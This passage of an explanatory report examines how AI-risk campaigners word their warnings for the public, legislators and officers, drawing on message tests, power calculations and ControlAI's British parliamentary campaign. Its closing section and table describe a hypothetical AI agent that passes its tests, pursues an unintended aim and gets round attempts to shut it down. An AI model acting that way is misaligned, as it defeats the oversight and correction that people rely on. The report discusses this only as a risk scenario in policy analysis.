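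Each of the 32 messages had only about 225 readers. The institute treated a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than one time in 20. Researchers who make dozens of comparisons at that threshold should expect a few false positives, and the supplement does not mention any correction for this. It also doesn't name the study's funder, although it says the institute consulted "project partners" about which messages to test.

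Whether a response counts as a success depends on the campaign's goal. FrameWorks Institute wants existential fears to recede, while a campaigner who warns about loss of control wants officials to take them seriously. The campaigner could also object that the reassurance doesn't address the danger, which does not depend on consciousness. For example, the agent that ran past the coin in the computer game did not need awareness to pursue the wrong objective.

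### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies appear to disagree about whether it helps to warn people of catastrophe, but they measured different things.

| Study | Participants | What differed | What researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state legislative offices | A story, facts or background on the sender | Attention | 34% more engagement with stories, 28% more with facts |
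| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people | Headlines about catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits | Concern | More concern about catastrophe and no less about immediate harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 messages on six themes | What people say would make them act | Jobs highest, existential risk lowest |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | Executives' warnings or a real incident | Reactions to a script | Catastrophe seemed more plausible after the incident |
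| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 Americans | Messages about how AI works and its biases | Understanding and support for policies | Changes of up to about 7% |

One person could give all the public's answers without contradicting herself. For example, a mother might worry more about extinction after reading a headline about it. She might still pick the message about children as the one that would make her write to her representative, because her son talks to a chatbot every evening. The headline might seem less far-fetched after she hears what happened at Hugging Face, and she might then feel calmer when someone tells her that AI is not conscious.

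A speaker therefore has to decide which response they need. Schiff and Schiff's results are the relevant ones for getting a legislator to come to a briefing, since attention is enough for that. The ranking of messages is more useful for getting voters to call their senators, though it is based on what people say they would do.

These results may also be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their message test on 20 and 21 October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face incident. If Engagious is right that the incident made catastrophe believable to people who had dismissed it, messages about existential risk might rank higher today. The FrameWorks Institute began its experiments before ChatGPT existed, and most Americans now know what a chatbot is.

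### Changing only the word

None of these five studies isolates the effect of a single word. The FrameWorks Institute came close by testing two messages with almost the same text, one saying that society's biases are often "echoed" in AI results and the other that they are often "amplified". But it compared each message with a control group that had read nothing, not with the other message.

For a 2019 report by GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans. They gave respondents a list of ten technologies, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, and asked one randomly chosen group which of these used AI. Other groups got the same question with "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" in place of "AI".

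The term changed the answers for nine of the ten technologies, with social robots the only exception. The difference was greatest for industrial robots. After adjustment for time spent on the survey, people asked about automation ticked about one more item than people asked about AI, and people asked about robotics ticked about half an item fewer. Zhang and Dafoe used a significance threshold ten times stricter than usual because they were making ten comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

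In another part of the survey, respondents rated how much they agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. On a scale from −2 to +2, average agreement was 1.49 for AI and about 1.40 for robots, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Together, the two tests suggest that a term can change what people have in mind without changing what they want done about it. The evidence is limited because the second test did not include "automation" or "machine learning", and because 82% of all respondents agreed that the technology needed careful management, which left little room for any term to increase support.

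None of the studies here compares "safety" with "security", "control" or "alignment". Somebody may have done so, perhaps privately for a campaign, but the people who argue about these words have not cited such a test. Researchers could easily design one that varies only the name of a proposed institute and then asks two questions, as Zhang and Dafoe did: what dangers people expect the institute to work on, and whether the government should fund it. "Security" might well bring more hackers and spies to mind than "safety" without increasing support for funding the institute.

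### How many people a test needs

Such a test would also need a lot of participants. Suppose that 50% of people support an AI Safety Institute, and that renaming it the AI Security Institute would raise support to 55%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of finding one that does not exist. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

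n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 = 1,560 people per wording. A common correction for small errors in the formula raises this to about 1,600 per wording, or 3,200 in total.

Comparing all four words with one another would take more people, about 2,400 per word or nearly 10,000 altogether, because testing six pairs requires a stricter threshold to avoid false positives. Online survey companies can recruit that many members of the public, but no one can find enough defence officials who work on AI.

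The example of five percentage points is not too small. The FrameWorks Institute tested messages that were whole paragraphs, and these changed answers by a few percent. One word in a longer text will probably have a smaller effect.

The entire US Congress would be too small for this test. If all 535 members took part and half saw each word, the smallest rise in support that researchers could reliably detect would be from 50% to about 62%. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators and received replies from 129 offices. If a sample of that size were split between two wordings, the smallest rise researchers could reliably detect would be from 50% to about 73%. To get 3,200 replies at that survey's response rate, researchers would have to write to more than 180,000 state legislators, about 25 times as many as there are.

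If a study of 60 officers finds no difference between "AI safety" and "AI security", one term may still work meaningfully better than the other, because a study that small could easily miss the difference. A study of this size that does find a statistically significant difference has probably overestimated it, because only a large measured difference would be significant in such a small sample.

Researchers can get more data from a small group by testing each person several times. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes how he briefed about 75 members of a southern state's legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four of them, picked at random. This produced about 300 briefings, and he could compare each legislator's support for the bills he had explained to them with their support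 for the others.

A test of wording could use this method. Each official would read a dozen short proposals for AI programmes, with "safety" or "security" assigned at random to each title. This would be more realistic than recruiting thousands of military officers, but twelve answers from one person provide less information than single answers from twelve people, because a generous official will approve most proposals whatever their titles. Officials might also notice that the wording varied and guess the purpose of the study.

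Some useful questions don't require a comparison. For example, a researcher could ask 50 officers to explain "loss of control of AI" in their own words. If 30 of them described autonomous weapons, the true share among similar officers would probably be between 46% and 74%. Even this imprecise estimate would be enough to show that speakers should explain the phrase before they rely on it.

### From the public to officials

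Some results from the public probably apply to officials as well. Legislators, like most people, responded to stories. Helfer and Van Aelst (2020) had Dutch and Swiss politicians read invented news reports and say whether they would take political action. Both groups reacted more strongly to negative coverage, but presenting a report as investigative journalism made no such difference.

In the same experiment, the Dutch politicians reacted to reports on subjects they specialised in, while the Swiss were more likely to take up subjects associated with their party. Helfer and Van Aelst link this difference to the two countries' electoral systems. A message about AI and children might therefore interest one politician because she sits on an education committee and another because his party campaigns on families. Members of the public who took part in a message test had neither of these reasons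 to be interested.

Professional knowledge is a greater obstacle. Most people have never learned what "control" means to an officer or "safety case" to an engineer, so a test with the public cannot reveal the misunderstandings these meanings cause. The results could even mislead, because "control" might work well with voters, who find it easy to understand, but badly with defence officials, who already use the word in several other ways.

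Party loyalty may also lead politicians to react to a word differently than voters do. A Republican staffer in Washington probably knows what Vance said about "AI safety" in Paris and may not want to be associated with the phrase. Many Republican voters have never heard of the speech, so they could respond warmly to "safety" in a survey while the staffer advises his senator to avoid it.

Results from the public can still matter to officials as information about voters. Trippenbach and colleagues hope to influence politicians this way, by having people worried about jobs and children press them to regulate AI. It can be enough for a senator to believe that her voters find the message about children compelling, even if she doesn't. A good public survey is better evidence of what voters find compelling than an experiment on senators.

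A large public experiment could also have settled Kyle's claim about his institute's name, because the claim was about what most people expect. But it would not have shown whether the defence and foreign policy officials in his Munich audience understood "security" as he did.

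## Which words have researchers and campaigners chosen for officials, and with what result?

People who brief officials on AI risk have had to choose their words without experimental evidence. Some use a word that officials already value, such as "security" or "reliability". Others keep the technical term and explain it, or describe what the system does in ordinary words. Most briefings mix these strategies, so their results are rarely good evidence about any one of them.

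### Borrowing, explaining and describing

Some speakers borrow words that officials already use, reasoning that officials act on aims they already have. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and CNAS presents alignment as something the armed forces need before they can use AI more widely. Neither had to interest officials in a new subject, but officials may keep thinking about the subject they already had in mind.

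In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers explain technical terms in plain English to the executives, in companies and regulators, who decide whether an AI model may go into use. Many of these executives lack a technical background, so the paper advises developers to assume that they will misunderstand terms left unexplained. Common words that specialists use in an unusual sense also need explaining. A developer who says that a system poses no "unacceptable risk" should define the phrase, for example by stating how many deaths or how large a financial loss would count, and at what probability.

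Explaining a term makes most sense for an official who will use it again. A regulator who reads safety cases every month needs to know what a safety case is, but a member of parliament with 45 minutes for the whole subject may never need the word "alignment".

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, relies mainly on descriptions rather than technical terms. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, warns in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" are likely to confuse people. She advises speakers to describe the underlying idea instead, for example with the line "AI is grown, not built". She explains that engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system learns from data, and its developers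 cannot see what it has learned by inspecting it.

Her reason is partly that legislators who support a campaign will have to repeat the explanation to colleagues and constituents. They can't do that if the argument was persuasive in the meeting but too complicated to remember.

She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft. Builders must prove that a bridge will carry several times its expected load, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it takes passengers. She argues that AI is comparable to other high-risk industries, which have to meet strict safety standards, so AI should meet them too. An opponent has to reject one of the premises. Andrew Ng would reject the first, since he thinks AI is more like a laptop than a badly designed aeroplane. García Martínez sees a more practical danger, that people in the meeting will end up discussing bridges instead of AI.

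A listener who accepts the comparison may conclude only that AI companies need an inspector, whereas by February 2026 ControlAI was arguing for a ban on superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody can develop it safely. The comparison can support a ban, because no sensible authority would approve a bridge that nobody knows how to make stand up. But the speaker has to add that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and many AI researchers would dispute that.

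### "Extinction" in the British Parliament

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. Nearly all the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

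ControlAI asked the parliamentarians to support a short public statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. It then distinguishes specialised AI, which helps science and public services, from superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a request that the British government keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

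ControlAI first showed this text to some staffers and members of parliament, who all said that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez writes that she sometimes believed them. But by mid-May 2025, one in three of the more than 70 legislators she had met had given their support, and by February 2026 the total had passed 100. In their assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. On 30 July, Ahmed (2026) gave the number as more than 125 in the Fortune article *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

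The staffers' prediction was clearly wrong, but it is less clear what the supporters agreed to. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so a cautious politician could defend it as accurate without believing that AI might kill everyone. The statement's own claim about superintelligence uses the word "security", so ControlAI borrowed a word as well as keeping an alarming one. The statement did not explain "superintelligent", although the briefing did.

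García Martínez deliberately attributes the warning to experts. If she said "AI poses an extinction risk", she writes, listeners would ask how, and she would have to prove it without much authority of her own. Instead, she shows them the experts' 2023 statement and its signatories. Parliamentarians read the names, and some remark that even Bill Gates is there. They then become curious about why the people building the technology are worried, and she can start to explain. The names may therefore have mattered more than any choice of words. However, similar warnings from company heads did not move the American conservatives in Engagious's dial tests.

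### Did the wording win the signatures?

No group of legislators saw a version of the statement without "extinction", so nobody knows how many would have signed it. A softer text might have attracted more supporters, or it might have attracted fewer because it gave them no reason to hurry. The people García Martínez met had also accepted an invitation to talk about AI risk, so they were unlike those who ignored it. According to lgonza, the 125 supporters were about 8.9% of all parliamentarians in the country.

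García Martínez's own account contains several other explanations for the campaign's growth. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because signing seemed risky when no colleague had done it. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters introduced her to others, and meetings became easier to arrange. Constituents were also writing to their representatives through ControlAI's website, and she took opinion polls and newspaper articles to meetings. Sexualised deepfakes made some members doubt that existing law was adequate, and AI was visibly improving.

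The share of listeners who signed after a meeting also rose, from one in three in May 2025 to about 48.5% a year later, counting the whole campaign. The statement seems to have stayed the same, and if so, its wording cannot explain the rise. Either later listeners were more willing to agree, or some earlier ones changed their minds and signed.

Many supporters may not have heard the briefing before they signed. The assessment reports more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78. Unless many meetings included several politicians, that leaves more than 40 supporters who signed before a meeting or without one. García Martínez's plain descriptions can't have persuaded them, though the statement itself or a colleague may have.

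Even with a proper experiment, ControlAI could have reliably detected only a large difference between wordings, because it had just 140 listeners. If it had given half of them a statement without "extinction", and a third of the others had signed the original, about 56% would have had to sign the softer text for its advantage to be reliably detectable by the usual standards.

In their assessment, lgonza and the co-author compared how quickly ControlAI and eight other British campaigns, on subjects such as climate change and a referendum on European Union membership, won endorsements. They did not compare different wordings. ControlAI gained its 125 supporters in 16 months, with about three staff working on Parliament and no contacts there at the start. Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign, won 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. They conclude that ControlAI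 recruited as fast as, or nearly as fast as, any of the other campaigns, with fewer advantages, and recommend that donors give it more money.

This is only partly an outside view. Both writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI, and that they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft. Their result also depends on the start date and on which supporters are counted. They count from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first requests for support to September, which would lower the rate from about 94 supporters a year to 75. Among members of the House of Commons, ControlAI had about 46 supporters, while the People's Pledge, which campaigned for the referendum, won 87 in about 12 months, though with famous backers and a sympathetic press.

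The campaign did well by all of these measures for a small group with an unfamiliar subject. But none of the eight campaigns was about AI, so the comparison can't show what effect the word "extinction" had. The result does suggest that a campaign can use the word and still succeed, at least when respected scientists have used it first.

### Advice not to begin with extinction

Other campaigners advise speakers to begin with harms that people can already see, and to mention extinction later or not at all. They can point to the message tests in which extinction did badly with the public. The Social Change Lab ran another test in March 2026, a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Human extinction came last among the harms that might move people to act, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100.

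García Martínez does not follow this advice, but her meetings show the reasons for it. The danger is so large that an individual can feel helpless. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask what they could do about it, and since then she has tried to mention practical steps much earlier. The danger can also seem absurd to people who know only today's products. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones. Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating the power of AI to attract investors. She answers that scientists with no such interest share the concern, and that some employees gave up valuable shares to speak publicly.

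A campaigner called Akash followed the cautious advice in Washington, where he held 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023. He and hath discuss them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He writes that he raised loss of control and superintelligence openly, but within a longer list that included less speculative dangers, such as malicious use. The staff seemed curious and open-minded, and many asked whether he had a draft bill. He thought the meetings mainly led them to think more about AI risk and give it higher priority.

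One commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* thought even this modest claim too hopeful, because congressional offices hire people who are good at pretending to listen. Akash now thinks it is more important to explain and emphasise sudden gains in capability and AI systems that automate AI research, and he sees more interest in these subjects than in 2023.

Volunteers for PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, were much more direct in 2026, asking congressional offices for a treaty with China and public statements on extinction risk. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, describes useful questions and some signs of interest but says the meetings were hard to evaluate. lgonza reports that ControlAI has also briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices, but gives no rate of support to compare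 with Britain's.

Officials are usually polite to visitors, so García Martínez gives little weight to praise and looks for actions that require something of the listener, such as signing, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event. By that standard, the British campaign has produced better evidence than either set of American meetings, though that evidence can't isolate the effect of a word.

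Some people object to the cautious advice. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares urges people who work on AI policy to say what they really believe, loudly and often. He argues that listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the belief that AI could kill everyone teaches them to treat it as shameful. A reader replied that confidence is useful, but that treating a belief as obvious is usually a mistake when the audience does not find it obvious.

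Several former American security officials endorsed Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, quotes a former director on the National Security Council and a former under secretary for homeland security. Because publishers print only praise, these endorsements show that some security professionals will publicly endorse such a warning, but not how many would refuse.

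The two sides are partly talking about different tasks, since a voter has to care enough to write to her representative, while a legislator who signs a statement has to be able to defend it. They also disagree less about order than it seems, because García Martínez doesn't open with her own prediction of extinction either, but with other people's predictions.

### Putting alignment to American conservatives

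In November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump's election victory, members of the American technology company AE Studio published *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a LessWrong post about how they had been talking to Republicans. They noted that fewer than 2% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists in their survey identified as conservative, and saw this as a reason to pay attention to a neglected audience.

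They kept the word "alignment" and attached it to conservative aims. They argued that preserving humanity and its values is conservative in the most basic sense, and that alignment would strengthen American leadership by making AI more useful. They also argued that an AI nobody controlled would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would. They explained how little developers understand about the inner workings of their models, and gave examples of weak security at AI companies and Chinese theft of technology.

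The post reports "significant receptivity" among congressional staff, think tank researchers and people connected with the House of Representatives' AI task force. Once listeners understood the problem, they began suggesting measures themselves, including more money for the American AI Safety Institute. AE Studio's staff were also pleased by the interest in a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they acknowledge would support the kind of work the company does.

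AE Studio doesn't say how many meetings it held or describe any refusals, so its report is a practitioner's impression. Seven months later, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. The officials responsible may not have been the ones AE Studio met, but good meetings were clearly a poor guide to what the government would do.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, borrowed much more of his audience's language. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including government staff. He posted the text on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He mentioned extinction first, but said that many people seemed strangely unconcerned about it. He spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence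 would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems in data centres to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate, and called superintelligence a false god.

Miller considered the talk fairly successful because it led to good questions, useful conversations and interest from conservative media. He did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong reader, had expected to approve of an appeal to conservative values but objected that Miller demonised possible allies. "Rationalists", a community that includes many people who work on AI safety, were among Miller's targets. Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that campaigners must morally stigmatise everyone who builds such systems.

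AE Studio's staff told Republicans that alignment and innovation support each other, while Miller told them in the talk that the AI industry was their enemy. A Republican who heard both would find it hard to tell that the speakers were worried about the same danger.

### What a borrowed word can cost

An official may agree to a different claim from the one a speaker intended. For example, an official who worries about Chinese theft of AI models has a good reason to fund better security at AI companies, but that security would do nothing about a model that pursues the wrong aim while its rightful owner is running it. The head of a think tank that briefs policymakers complains of such a mismatch in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post that says policymakers are paying attention but are "still worried about the wrong risks". The writer admits to an interest,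 since the think tank exists to correct this.

Supporters of a campaign can bring other aims to it, as some of ControlAI's have in Britain. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords and a leading supporter, told Ahmed that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. She also said that she would count major investment in British AI as part of success, so that the country depends less on American and Chinese models. The two aims are compatible, but the second is unrelated to extinction, and other signatories may care mainly about something like it. Signing a call for "binding regulation" also doesn't necessarily mean supporting the prohibition that ControlAI now wants.

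The word can also limit the policies a speaker can argue for. AE Studio's staff told readers that a conservative approach did not require slowing progress, and that the new government would not tolerate alignment methods that made AI less capable. They hoped for methods that would make it both safer and better. Their position does no harm if researchers find such methods, but if they don't, a speaker who has promised safety without trade-offs has no argument left for a safeguard that slows progress or makes AI less capable.

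The goal in the same post is AI that is "reliably under American control and aligned with American interests". Extinction would affect everyone, but this goal leaves out most of the world. One reader found alignment to a single group undesirable but probably inevitable. Another wrote a satirical dialogue in which two drivers race towards each other and one adds horsepower because his country must be first. He meant that appealing to the need to win a race may encourage the speed that makes a crash likely.

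A careful definition can limit this narrowing. In March 2026 British members of parliament proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cyber security bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". The words "or operational" cover disasters that involve no attacker, which "security" alone might seem to exclude. The amendment also defines such an emergency to include a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm to human life. The House had not considered it by early May.

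The third risk is to the speaker's reputation. García Martínez tells campaigners not to change their message to please a party, because listeners talk to each other and will stop trusting someone who is inconsistent. Her rule is to avoid arguments that others can't repeat. She had expected Labour and Conservative members to need different approaches, but found that a member's background in computing, or having a child who worked in technology, affected a meeting more than the member's party did.

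Miller's talk shows how easily a message meant for one audience can reach another. He wanted to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, and told Sotala that he might talk to liberals about economic inequality instead. Sotala pointed out that a liberal who read the conservative version might decide AI was worth supporting, since it described the technology as a project of the left. A speaker can mention different harms to different audiences without lying, but Miller had also told conservatives that the left was to blame.

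Officials have some reason to be suspicious of language tailored to them. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the AI debate as a "cacophony of coded language" and warns that lawmakers who miss the subtext may also miss a proposal's real consequences.

### One claim for three listeners

People who adapt their words can reply that doing so is honest when the claim stays the same. A doctor who says "heart attack" to a patient and "myocardial infarction" to a colleague is not deceiving either of them. AE Studio's staff similarly advise campaigners to look for values they share with conservatives and not to feign allegiance.

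Barrett and colleagues advise developers to state the chance that a harm will happen rather than the chance that it won't, because the second version may encourage people to take risks. Both versions are true, but choosing one for its effect steers the listener, so stating both would be fairer.

Many AI safety researchers would accept that an AI agent acting on its own could learn an aim its developers did not intend, pass its tests anyway, and then work around people's attempts to stop it. At worst this could kill everyone, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is. As a test of the reply, the table gives a version of this claim for an engineer, a legislator and an officer, each with a shorter version that sounds similar but means something else.

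| Listener | The same claim | A different claim |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The hazard is an AI agent that pursues an objective outside its specification and defeats its own shutdown. Training can cause this without a broken part or an attacker, and acceptance tests may miss it. The worst case is the death of everyone. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the likelihood. | AI components need to be more reliable. |
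| Legislator | A company could release an AI agent that passes its tests and then pursues an aim nobody gave it. When people try to switch it off, it may find a way round them. No criminal or foreign state has to be involved. At worst everyone could die, and nobody knows how likely that is. | AI companies should pay for the harm their products do. |
| Officer | An AI agent could pass its trials, then pursue an objective no commander gave it and resist recall. This could happen without enemy action, and the agent need not be part of a weapon. The worst case is the death of everyone, at home and abroad. Nobody can say how likely it is. | An enemy could turn our AI against us. |

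The statements in the right-hand column may well be true, and they are easier to agree with. But an engineer could make a system more reliable at pursuing the wrong objective, as in the CNAS example of a targeting system that learned the wrong targets. A compensation law would not help if nobody survived. An officer who protects the network against hackers has done nothing to stop an AI agent that can cause harm without a hacker's involvement.

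The longer versions pass the test because they agree on the cause, the failure of testing, the difficulty of stopping the system, the worst outcome and the uncertainty. The legislator could read the officer's version and find nothing that the speaker had kept from her. She might notice that the requests differ, perhaps with the engineer asked for better tests, the legislator for a law and the officer for limits on an agent's access. Different requests are reasonable because the three have different powers, as long as the speaker would tell any of them what the others were asked to do.

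Familiar words can still be misunderstood. In MIL-STD-882E, a single death is enough for the category "catastrophic", so a safety engineer told that the worst case from AI is "catastrophic" would recognise the word but underestimate the claim by billions of lives. "Objective" carries a smaller risk with a military officer, who may think of a hill or a bridge to capture.

The speaker can find such mistakes by asking the listener to explain the danger in their own words. If the officer answers that the base needs better protection against hackers, he has agreed to the claim in the right-hand column.
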